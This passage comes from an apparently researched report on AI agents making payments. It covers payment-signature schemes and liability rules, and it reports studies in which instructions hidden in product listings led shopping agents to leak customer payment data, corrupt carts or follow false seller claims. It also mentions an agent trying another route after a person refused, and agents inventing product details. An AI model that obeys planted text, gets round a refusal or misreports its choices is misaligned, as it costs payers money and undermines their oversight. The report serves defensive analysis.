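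The holder of such a signature can still misuse it in three ways. A stranger can submit it first and leave the payer without the data, as in *Five Attacks*. The holder can also delay the payment until it expires. The median payment in the sample had 296 seconds left before expiry when it settled, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. Someone can also present one payment for two requests at the same price. Within 20-second slices of the sample, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount, as the example firm's one-cent payments would. A seller can tell such payments apart by recording which single-use number came with each request.

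The study did not observe anyone using these opportunities for harm. Its sample contains only EIP-3009 payments, whose recipient is always fixed, so it does not show how many agents sign permits or approvals, which let someone redirect money.

### Tying a signature to an order

The single-use number in an EIP-3009 transfer is normally random, but the payer's wallet can choose any value. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol uses this freedom to tie the signature to an order. Coinbase built it with Shopify, which provides software for online shops, and it supports USDC payments in Shopify's stores. Shopify's *Commerce Payments Protocol* and *Signed but Unbound* together explain how it works:

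1. The shop sets out the payment terms: the receiver, token, maximum amount, expiry times, fee limits and operator, which is the party that may submit the payment. The terms also include a random value, so that two orders at the same price have different terms.
2. The wallet computes a hash of the terms, uses it as the single-use number, and signs.
3. The operator sends the terms and the signature to the protocol's contracts, which compute the hash again.
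4. If the operator has changed the receiver or any other term, the hash is different, the signature no longer matches, and the token contract refuses to pay.

The shop can compute the hash from its own record of the order, so it can tell which order the payment is for. The protocol also uses EIP-3009's "receive" version, which only the named payee can submit. That payee is one of the protocol's contracts, and the protocol accepts instructions only from the named operator, so a stranger who copies the signature cannot use it.

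A thief who took control of the operator could not send the money to a different receiver. According to Base's *Security*, the thief could still block or cancel payments, or charge the highest fee the signed terms allow. The payer's wallet should therefore check the fee limit as well as the price.

A drawback of this protection is that the wallet's signing screen shows the protocol's contract as the payee, not the seller. An allowlist containing only the data seller's address would therefore block the payment, but might allow a permit that names the seller as spender. The wallet needs to compute the hash from the approved terms itself and show those terms to the payer.

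Mandatelock, the researchers' own contract, is a smaller version for immediate payments, without holds or refunds. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. It has the same drawback, because MetaMask displayed Mandatelock's address but not the merchant's name or the order.

| Signature | Who can submit it | Tied to the order | Payee that the wallet shows | Network fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
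| x402's usual transfer | anyone | no | the merchant | $0.00072 |
| The same, with a hash of the terms | anyone | yes | the merchant | about the same |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | the operator | yes | the protocol's contract | $0.00138 |
| Mandatelock | the facilitator | yes | Mandatelock | $0.00090 |

The fees are for mid-November 2026, and the facilitator or operator pays them. For a one-cent request, the option in the second row is the best value because it ties the payment to the order at almost no cost, and a stranger could at most disrupt a one-cent purchase. The Machine Payments Protocol's software already does something similar by default, tying the single-use number to the requested web address when the server supplies it, but both sides need the protocol's extension.

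The Commerce Payments Protocol suits the hotel better because it can hold the money before the hotel collects it, but the protocol accounted for only 0.5% of the sampled payments. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed a specification for using the protocol with x402, which x402's developers accepted in May 2026. A specification alone does not make the protocol available, and in August Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* still listed only x402's three older schemes for its simplified software kit.

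### Which signatures to let an agent request

For the data job, the agent should be able to request only one type of signature: an EIP-3009 transfer of one cent to the data seller that expires within a minute. x402's specification, *Scheme: exact on EVM*, recommends this type for tokens that support it, including USDC, so a standard client needs nothing else. The firm should apply these rules to other requests:

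- **Approvals, EIP-2612 permits and Permit2 signatures without a witness:** refuse them. Some x402 software asks for an approval or permit that names Permit2 itself as the spender. This moves no money alone, but later Permit2 signatures can then draw on the wallet. A firm that pays in USDC doesn't need it.
- **Permit2 transfers with a witness:** allow them only if the seller's token lacks EIP-3009, and only if the spender is a settlement contract that the firm has verified.
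- **ERC-7710 delegations:** have a person sign them, after checking the limits on the total, the recipient, the function and the time.
- **Signed transactions for the agent to submit later:** refuse them. An ordinary token transfer has no expiry, so the agent could hold it for months.
- **EIP-7702 authorizations:** refuse them. They install code that can act for the whole account, and an ordinary purchase doesn't require one.

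The signing service has to check the type of message as well as its contents. USDC's contract accepts both permits and EIP-3009 transfers, so a rule that checks only which contract a message is for, like Coinbase's sample rule, will let both through. A stricter rule for the data job could look like this:

```python
def may_sign(msg):
    if msg.type != "TransferWithAuthorization":    # an EIP-3009 transfer
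        return False
    if msg.chain != 8453 or msg.contract != USDC_ON_BASE:
        return False
    return (msg.to == DATA_SELLER
            and msg.value <= 10_000                # $0.01
            and msg.valid_before <= now() + 60)    # one minute
```

This rule belongs in the service that holds the key, not the x402 client. The service still needs the monthly cap. If the firm's wallet provider doesn't accept custom rules, the firm can test the wallet by requesting a signature on a one-cent permit naming the data seller. If the wallet signs it, the address list is not enough to stop a redirected payment.

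## Wrong purchases that pass every limit

An agent can book a $360 room at an approved hotel for the wrong week without breaking any of the firm's limits.

Purchases like this have three main causes. A seller or a planted text may have deceived the agent, the agent may have made its own mistake, or the site or assistant that ranked the options may earn more from some than from others. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a list of approved merchants keeps out an unknown dishonest seller but doesn't stop an agent from misreading a date.

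### Sellers that deceive the agent

Debi and colleagues built their AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials without interference, it never put an unsuitable product first. When they hid instructions for the agent in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials, and in six it clearly conflicted with what the user wanted. In a separate test, where the user was the attacker, the agent revealed another customer's data in two of ten trials. Ten trials of one task are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they show that AP2's signatures don't protect the choice of product.

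*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tested the same idea on a larger scale with AP2's own sample agent. Instructions hidden in product listings made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of trials and corrupted the cart in 56%, with each attack tested in 50 scenarios. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's small default model, and refined the wording of the attacks over three rounds, so the figures show what a persistent attacker could achieve against a cheap model.

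Another attack in the same study used a false claim rather than an instruction. For example, the seller said that a cheaper product was no longer available, and the agent recommended a more expensive one. This is harder to defend against, because developers can train a model to ignore commands in a listing, but a shopping agent has to rely on some of what sellers write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a hidden instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32, although the two sets of scenarios differed.

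| Model | Recommended the more expensive product after a false claim |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Newer or more expensive models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the 2.5 version it replaces, and the Pro model did little better. Claude Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product. A payer therefore has to test the exact model it will use and retest after an upgrade.

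The test also has to present the false claim the way a shop would, on a web page. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page. Three other wordings succeeded in 7 to 12 of 12 trials each. The same page without a false claim never changed the assistant's recommendation.

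Sellers can also influence an agent without lying. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more an agent would pay because of one sentence in a listing, such as a best-seller claim. They offered seven models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines, added the sentence to one product, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences they tested each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase these sentences could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A 21.4% increase would raise the price of a $300 hotel room to $364, which would still be within the firm's cap. Not all of that premium is an error, because a true popularity claim is useful information. The models tested were also mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o.

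### The agent's own mistakes

Agents also choose badly when nobody is trying to influence them. *EComAgentBench* (2026) contains 662 shopping tasks in which the user's wishes are spread across the request, a profile and the answers to follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 57.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 in 47.0% and GPT-5 in 39.6%. GPT-5.4 finished 99.4% of its tasks, so finishing a task is poor evidence that the agent found the right product.

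In one case in *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a buyer wanted the best quality available for at most $140, with a warranty of at least 12 months. Two products qualified, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly bought the cheaper one, and the simulated marketplace accepted the order because it met the price and warranty limits.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces, including one for short stays, where exactly one product was best for each request. When the sites presented products neutrally, agents from five model families bought the best one in 78.6% of attempts. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the order in which the user stated two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. In 86 of 100 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the product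 that best met the first preference among those it had inspected, although the user hadn't ranked the two. The manager should therefore state priorities explicitly, for example "distance from the conference first, then price".

Changing a request partway through also causes errors. *RealWorldShop* (2026) found that agents struggled to carry a revised requirement through the rest of a shopping session. GPT-5's average score fell from 1.45 for individual replies to 1.20 for whole sessions. If a trip moves by a day, starting a new request is safer than correcting the old one.

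Some agents barely compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where businesses send proposals to buyers' agents. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, so replying fast could help a business more than offering a good price.

An agent's account of its choice may be wrong too. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) found that two models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B, invented product attributes at rates of 24% and 25%, compared with about 5.5% for the other six. Their errors with prices and totals were rarer, at about 3%. A manager who relies on the agent's summary could therefore approve a purchase based on a correct price and an invented description.

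### Rankings that serve someone else

A shopping site may have a reason to recommend products that are worse for the buyer. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that some sites charge sellers a fee based on the sale price, so the sites earn more when a buyer chooses a more expensive version of a product.

Li and colleagues tested how agents respond to such incentives by turning on eight common sales practices in their marketplaces, including sponsored placement, urgency messages and fees that appear late. The sites still gave accurate prices and product details, all of which the agent could find before buying. Purchases of the best product fell from 78.6% to 17.3%.

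Sponsored placement did the most damage on its own, reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the general shop from 100% to 63.3%. Late fees reduced it to 83.3%. Moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot raised visits to its page from 45 to 60 in 60 attempts, and purchases from 0 to 48.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) seems to conflict with this result, since it found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. Both results could be right if agents treat the word "sponsored" as a negative signal but still favour whatever the site displays prominently. The study also found that an "Overall Pick" tag made agents much more likely to choose a product, so a site could steer them with its own endorsements too.

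Newer models resisted the sales practices better. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, where it succeeded 90% of the time under neutral conditions, it failed all 50 attempts with the sales practices in place, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results.

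Running all eight practices together was a stress test, so these rates don't predict how often agents fail on real sites. But they do support the firm's choice of three named hotels, because a marketplace can't control which hotels an agent sees first if the agent compares them on their own websites.

The assistant may have a conflict of interest, as when OpenAI charged merchants a fee on each Instant Checkout sale. Constantin reports that OpenAI is not taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now, which removes one reason to favour particular sellers, but payers should reassess this if the terms change.

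Users can partly counter sponsored recommendations with a short extra prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 language models and found that such a prompt removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The manager could ask for a table of every suitable room at the three hotels, with total prices.

People, too, can be persuaded by an assistant. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books substantially more often when an assistant actively promoted them than when they appeared through ordinary search placement. When participants later chose between keeping the book and taking $1, their choices showed no significant harm. Even so, a manager who has just discussed hotels with the agent is not a fully independent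 check on its recommendation.

### What the approval screen has to show

A person's approval can catch mistakes from all three causes, because the person knows what the purchase is for. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect the payer: a compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that follows. European rules for remote payments already require, similarly, that the payer see the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the approval.

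AP2 bars language models from running the consent screen. Tests by Kodathala and colleagues, in which 15 language models were asked to approve or refuse 23 harmful actions, support that rule. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read a card that a separate program had generated from the actual request. When reading the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The tests did not include people, who may read less carefully than the models.

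The agent's explanation can undo the benefit of an accurate approval screen. In a simulation of an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the screen included the agent's explanation and 5% when it didn't. The firm's own program should therefore write the screen and leave the explanation out.

Accurate details of a $360 room won't tell the manager that a suitable one was available for $250. The screen should therefore include an alternative as well as the proposed purchase:

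| On the screen | Hotel booking | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own words | "a decent room near the conference in Lisbon for 9 and 10 March, up to $400" | the agent misunderstood the request |
| Dates | check in 9 March, check out 11 March, two nights | wrong nights |
| Merchant | the name and address in the firm's own list | a similar name or another branch |
| Total | $360, including taxes and fees | a fee that appeared late |
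| Cancellation | free until 2 March | a room the firm can't return |
| Cheapest suitable room at the approved hotels | $250 at the second hotel | the agent stopped searching or someone steered it |

The program can fill in these lines only if the hotels publish the information. *Get In, Decide, Prove* assessed 330 merchants and found that only about one in three published enough for a ranked score. Among those, the full price was the term most often left unclear. If the program can't determine the full price, it should mark it as unknown and pause the booking.

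### Splitting a purchase to avoid approval

Suppose the firm required approval only for payments above $200. The agent could book the two nights in Lisbon separately at $180 each and spend $360 without asking anyone. It might split the booking on purpose if it had been deceived, or innocently because the hotel sells the nights separately.

The threshold should therefore apply to a running total. By default, the test system that Kodathala and colleagues built requires a new approval if, within ten minutes, a user's actions total more than $200 or number more than five. This would catch the second night if the agent booked it immediately, but not if it waited eleven minutes. For the hotel job, it would be better to keep the running total over the whole trip.

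An AP2 budget has the same weakness if the company that checks it keeps no record of earlier payments. The example firm avoids the problem for hotels because every booking needs approval.

### How much attention people pay

Most of the evidence on repeated approvals comes from agents that write code or manage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Some of these users had faced hundreds of prompts in a session. A payment prompt is easier to understand than a computer command, so the problem may be milder for purchases.

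A long record of approvals is also weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Even the thousand approvals that Visa's product chief had in mind would be poor evidence of the agent's reliability if the user stopped reading after the first fifty.

A refusal can also fail to stop the agent. One practitioner in the study refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. So when the manager refuses a hotel booking, the program should block all further bookings for that trip until the manager gives new instructions.

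Figures on how much attention drops are less reliable. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats another source's figure of up to 50% more errors under repeated prompts. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a flood of requests got a harmful action approved 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of prompts. That result depends on how the researchers assumed a tired person would behave.

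A firm can measure its own reviewers instead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or refuse a proposal. It also recommends occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the system will block even if the reviewer approves it. If the manager takes two seconds to approve a booking for the wrong city, the approval step is not working.

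OpenAI requires a security check for every ChatGPT Wallet purchase at launch. This is a sensible way to start, because consumers buy things much less often than software buys data, and a few seconds of checking is better than a wrong order. The objection is that someone still has to be available to review each purchase, so the agent only makes checkout faster. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative to asking the user in commercial agents is often approval by a language model, which users may have little or no control over.

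The objection is weak for the hotel, since most of the work is searching and the manager approves only one booking per trip. It is much stronger for the data job. For the subscription, ordinary code can trigger an approval request only when the terms change, so the firm doesn't have to choose between constant prompts and a language model's judgement.

### Checks that don't rely on attention

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tested two ordinary limits against manipulated purchases. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments the agent had redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the agreed price rejected all 534 inflated charges, but it accepted all 597 unwanted extras because they left the total unchanged. AP2's sample agent for purchases with a user present sets neither limit, so developers who start from it have to add them.

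The study's main defence is a checker that records each product and price when the agent displays them, then checks that the cart contains only displayed products, at the same prices and in the requested quantity. It also checks that the total equals the sum of the items and that the payment goes to the merchant that displayed them. Persuasive wording can't change the result because the checker doesn't interpret the seller's text. In the study, it caught all seven types of altered cart without rejecting a legitimate one.

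A scanner that looked for suspicious text did worse. When attackers could see its verdicts and try again, 79% of their instructions to alter the cart got past it. It also had a false alarm rate of 12% in one demanding test.

The checker cannot detect whether the agent chose the right product. It accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had led to a more expensive choice, because those carts matched the listings. To catch such cases, the study proposes asking the user whenever the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one.

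According to the study, stating a budget avoids unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. That holds only if the budget is close to the price of the cheaper option. With a $370 budget, a false claim could lead the agent to book a $360 room instead of a $250 one without triggering a prompt. The firm should therefore show the cheaper room on the approval screen even when the booking is within budget. The rule would also miss an error like Claude Sonnet 5's, because the model bought the cheaper product when the buyer wanted the better one.

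A structured check before buying can help an agent that searches too little. *CAVEAT* has the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing. Before buying, the agent can use a tool to argue that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change its choice. This raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, from 11.7% to 66.7% in the general shop, while similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 30.0%. In a small test of lodging tasks, success rose from 16.7% to 50.0%, so half the bookings were still wrong. The purchases also took about 2.6 times as long. Because the agent does the checking itself, the check protects better against hasty shopping than against deception.

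A cooling-off delay gives a person time to notice a mistake after the first approval. The firm's program could hold an approved order overnight, which would also reduce the pressure from a seller's claim that only one room is left. None of the experiments above tested such a delay, and the firm could lose the room if the claim is true. For the hotel, the firm can instead book a room with free cancellation and have the manager review the booking the next morning.

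A delay makes no sense for one-cent data requests, because an agent often needs the data within seconds. The firm can instead compare a sample of each month's records with another source and stop buying if too many are wrong.

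## Stopping payments, recovering money and bearing the loss

When the manager finds a payment that nobody approved, the first job is to prevent the next one. Telling the agent to stop is a poor way to do this, because a deceived agent may carry on and a thief with a copied card number doesn't need the agent. The firm should act in this order:

1. Freeze the card, or cut the wallet off from its money.
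2. Cancel the agent's logins, sessions and API keys.
3. Shut down the program that runs the agent, and keep its logs.
4. Tell the card issuer or bank in writing that the agent may no longer pay.
5. Tell the sellers, and ask them to cancel open orders.

The fourth step may look like a formality, but under US rules it can decide who bears any later loss.

### How fast each method stops

| Method | How to stop it | When that takes effect | What can still go through |
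|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped card | set it to inactive | at the next authorization request | captures of approved payments, and force posts |
| Payment token | revoke it, or freeze the card behind it | at the next charge | captures of approved payments |
| AP2 mandate | freeze the card that it names, or let it expire | at the next charge, or at the expiry time | captures of approved bookings |
| Allowance, spend permission or delegation | revoke it from the owner's account | when the blockchain records the change | transfers recorded earlier, and money the agent has already drawn |
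| Signing service | suspend the agent's access | at the next request for a signature | signed payments that haven't expired |

A card is the easiest payment method to stop. The firm's program changes the card's status to "inactive", and Stripe declines new requests until the firm reactivates it. The freeze doesn't undo a booking that Stripe has already approved. If a separate agent watches for suspicious charges, it should send freeze requests to a small program rather than hold the key itself, because a key that can freeze a card can also raise its limit.

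A mandate is harder to withdraw because the firm can't retrieve copies that a hotel or credential provider already holds. The firm can freeze the single-use card named in the mandate, which is quicker than waiting for the mandate to expire.

Suspending a signing service prevents new signatures, but existing ones remain valid until they expire. The data job's signatures expire within a minute, so a client paying once a second would have at most about 60 still valid, worth $0.60 in total. USDC's contract lets the payer cancel a signed payment by its number, but the cancellation has to reach the blockchain before the payment does.

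Permits are more dangerous because, even after the firm sets a spender's allowance to zero, anyone who holds an unused permit can submit it before its deadline and create the allowance again. The safest response is to move the whole balance to a new wallet and never refill the old one, because no signature can draw on an empty account. The firm can do this with a smart account whose key it holds. In the Circle wallet, the one-cent cap and the payee list would also block the firm's own transfer, so ending the agent's session is faster.

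### When a revocation arrives too late

Revoking an agent's permission on a blockchain is a transaction, so it can take effect too late to stop a payment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which Alice withdraws an agent's right to trade while a $50,000 trade is waiting. The design holds every trade for 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice revokes the right five blocks after the agent submits the trade, so the revocation is final around block 25 and the trade fails at block 64. If she had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final at about block 70, possibly too late to stop the trade.

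The waiting period protects Alice. An ordinary USDC transfer has none and often settles within seconds, so revoking an allowance usually stops only later payments. A firm that wants time to stop large transfers needs an account that delays them for longer than a revocation takes.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two approaches. A service can check a revocation list before each action, which adds a network request, or the agent can hold a credential that lasts about five minutes and keep renewing it. With the second approach, the firm stops the agent by refusing the next renewal. A faulty data client could make 300 more one-cent payments in those five minutes, losing $3, but the $2 daily cap would stop it sooner.

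Sellers also need to know when a firm revokes an agent's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that, under common law, revocation ends the agent's actual authority but not its ostensible authority, the authority it still appears to have. The firm can therefore remain bound by a booking that a hotel accepts in good faith without knowing about the revocation. The paper proposes sending each revocation to every business that deals with the agent and recording when it arrives, so that a contract can set out who bears any loss between sending and receipt. The example firm can achieve much the same result by emailing three hotels and one software seller.

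### Disputing a card charge

Stripe's example of an overcharge is a $75 authorization followed by a $92 capture. Recovering the $17 takes five steps:

1. The firm's program compares the final charge with the original authorization and finds the difference.
2. It creates a dispute for 1700 cents, not the whole $92, and gives "no_valid_authorization" as the reason.
3. It adds an explanation with both amounts.
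4. It submits the dispute, and Stripe sends it to the card network.
5. It watches for the result and records any money that comes back.

The fourth step is easy to miss because Stripe sends nothing to the network when the program only creates a dispute. If the firm doesn't submit the dispute within 110 days of the charge clearing, it expires. For a hotel charge that clears on 12 March 2027, the last day to submit is 30 June.

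The firm may not recover the full $17. If the merchant were a New York hotel and the card a Visa, the network's 15% allowance would let the hotel capture $86.25. The firm would then have a strong claim to only the last $5.75, unless the hotel had no reason for the extra charge. The firm might ask the merchant first, since a correction could be quicker than a dispute.

Stripe also describes agents that file disputes automatically. A program can safely detect a mismatch, but a person should check whether the guest had breakfast before the firm disputes a breakfast charge.

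This procedure works because the issuer has both amounts in its records. It doesn't help with a $360 room booked for the wrong week, because the authorized and captured amounts match. If the hotel supplied the room it sold, the firm has to rely on the hotel's cancellation policy.

### Refunds for stablecoin payments

A payer can't dispute a settled USDC payment as they could a card payment. The seller can return the money in a new payment, but the payer can't use the blockchain to force a refund. For larger purchases, several designs therefore use escrow, where a third party or a smart contract holds the money until the seller delivers.

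*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found both arrangements in x402 payments to agents that sell services. In direct payments, USDC goes straight to the selling agent's wallet. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's similarly named protocol, x402 payments go into a shared escrow contract. The contract later pays the seller, minus platform and evaluator fees.

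The Commerce Payments Protocol from Coinbase and Shopify has the most complete set of operations, as Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe them:

| Operation | Who starts it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | the operator, with the payer's signature | it moves into escrow for a limited time |
| Capture | the operator | it goes to the seller, minus a fee |
| Charge | the operator, with the payer's signature | it goes through escrow to the seller in one step |
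| Void | the operator | it returns to the payer before capture |
| Reclaim | the payer, once the authorization expires | it returns to the payer |
| Refund | the operator, before the refund period ends | some or all of it returns after capture |

The payer's strongest right is to reclaim the money, because this needs nobody else's agreement, but the right ends once the payment is captured. After that, the payer depends on the operator for a refund, and the seller or operator must have the money to pay it.

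Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose rules for that later stage. The hotel's booking system calculates the refund from the hotel's cancellation terms. The money comes first from the hotel's account, then from a reserve held back from its earlier sales, then from payments it hasn't yet received, and finally from the operator's pool. The operator also limits how much refundable business each seller can take on, and it counts a sale against that limit when it quotes the price. If it counted sales only later, a seller with $90,000 of refundable sales and a $100,000 limit could receive a hundred $1,000 quotes at once and end up with $190,000 of refundable sales.

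The timing of a hotel booking favours the seller. The operator pays when the hotel confirms the booking, and the payer then has a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge the evidence. The refund period lasts 30 days, or as long as the hotel's cancellation terms if those are longer. A guest who booked in December and found no room in March could miss both deadlines. The proposal acknowledges that the hotel might still owe a refund by law, but the payer would have to pursue it outside the system. For a trip booked months ahead, a card's 110-day window, which starts at the charge, usually protects the payer better.

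*TessPay* (2026) proposes checking the work before releasing payment, along with a way to resolve disputes. This suits jobs with a testable result, such as code that must pass certain tests. A checker could confirm that a hotel booking exists, but it would need the manager's original request to confirm that the dates are right.

### What counts as unauthorized in the United States

Under federal law, Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers electronic payments from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments.

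The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* gives the text of Regulation Z and its official comments. Card use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50, and nothing if the thief used only the card's details online. The issuer must investigate before it can hold the cardholder liable, and it can't reject a claim just because there is no police report. According to the statute on OpenJurist, the issuer must also prove that the conditions for liability are met.

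When a payer has authorized an agent to buy things, the agent's purchases will rarely count as unauthorized. Under one comment, a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker is liable for that person's purchases, even those beyond what the cardholder allowed, until the cardholder notifies the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The comment doesn't mention software. A court might treat an agent like the coworker, or it might treat the agent as a tool and its purchases as the cardholder's own. In either case, the payer bears the cost if the agent books the wrong room.

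Regulation E leads to the same result. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes its definition of unauthorized transfers, which excludes those made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer notifies the bank that the person is no longer authorized. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* says the consumer is "fully liable" if that person makes transfers beyond the authority the consumer gave.

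The two regulations may differ when a thief deceives the agent:

| What happened | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Personal bank account or debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | authorized | authorized |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | the payer is liable until it notifies the issuer | the payer is liable until it notifies the bank |
| A thief tricked the agent into revealing the card details, then used them | probably unauthorized | probably unauthorized |
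| Planted text made the agent itself pay the thief | arguably unauthorized | less clear |

The last row depends on the wording of two regulatory comments. Regulation Z's comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which could include someone who planted the text. Regulation E's comment mentions only a person who obtained the card or login by fraud. If the thief never had the card or login, the bank can argue that the customer's own agent made the payment.

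The example firm has less protection than a consumer. Regulation Z's $50 limit applies to business credit cards, although an issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organization's employees can agree on different terms. But a card that spends money the firm has already deposited is not a credit card, and BankersOnline quotes Regulation E as covering only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The prepaid Stripe card is therefore probably not covered by either regulation, so the firm would have to rely on its contract and the card network's rules. The prepaid balance is still the better choice for the firm because it limits losses from the agent's own mistakes, for which neither regulation provides a refund.

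Regulation Z also lets consumers withhold payment from the card issuer in a dispute over what they bought, if they have first tried to resolve it with the merchant. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase took place depends on state law. This right doesn't cover business purchases or debit cards. The buyer must also have a claim against the merchant, and someone who wanted different dates may have none against a hotel that provided the dates it sold.

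### European rules and card-network rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, whether a payment is authorized depends on consent rather than authority. The payer must have consented in the way agreed with the bank, and the consent can cover a series of payments. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, if the customer reports it promptly and within 13 months. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. UK rules are similar, with a limit of £35. Banks can exclude some of these protections in contracts with businesses, although the UK protects the smallest firms.

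Neither set of rules was written with AI agents in mind. If the payer approved the exact purchase with a fingerprint, that would be strong evidence of consent. If the payer gave an agent a standing permission, the bank could argue that the permission covered the whole series of payments, and the payer could argue that it never covered the disputed one. A record that someone used the correct card details doesn't necessarily prove consent, so the outcome could depend on the signed limits or the approval log.

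European consumers can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if they agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with hotel extras.

A consumer might still recover the money under a card network's rules. As Cross notes, the networks wrote these rules for human buyers, and by default the merchant bears the loss from a disputed agent purchase. A customer who tells the bank "I didn't buy this" could therefore win a dispute that they would lose under the regulations. A merchant with a signed mandate or a record of a fingerprint check would be better able to contest the claim.

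### Banks that leave the loss with the customer

According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer, and it may block such tools. Customers are also responsible when someone they have let into their accounts acts through the bank's own AI tools. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

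Under its terms, Citi treats everything an authorized outside agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack, according to 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, on the Korean news site Wikitree. The article also lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks that have changed their terms.

A clause that makes customers bear losses from an agent's mistakes adds little to Regulation E, which already leaves those losses with them. A clause that does the same for hacking may not be enforceable. If a thief got the login through fraud, the transfer may be unauthorized under Regulation E, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let banks make consumers waive its protections. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these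 losses to customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

The banks' concern is reasonable because a login gives an agent far more power than one purchase requires. A panel covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) made this point and said that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. Charles Schwab, one of the firms that stop outside agents from moving money, blocks at least ten login attempts by unauthorized agents each week, according to Cross.

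*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that customers should be able to authorize an agent for one task and later withdraw permission without losing their account. Withdrawing permission would cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending automated actions. A scoped card already works much like this for purchases, and the firm should use one instead of sharing a bank login.

### Authorized, delivered and wrong

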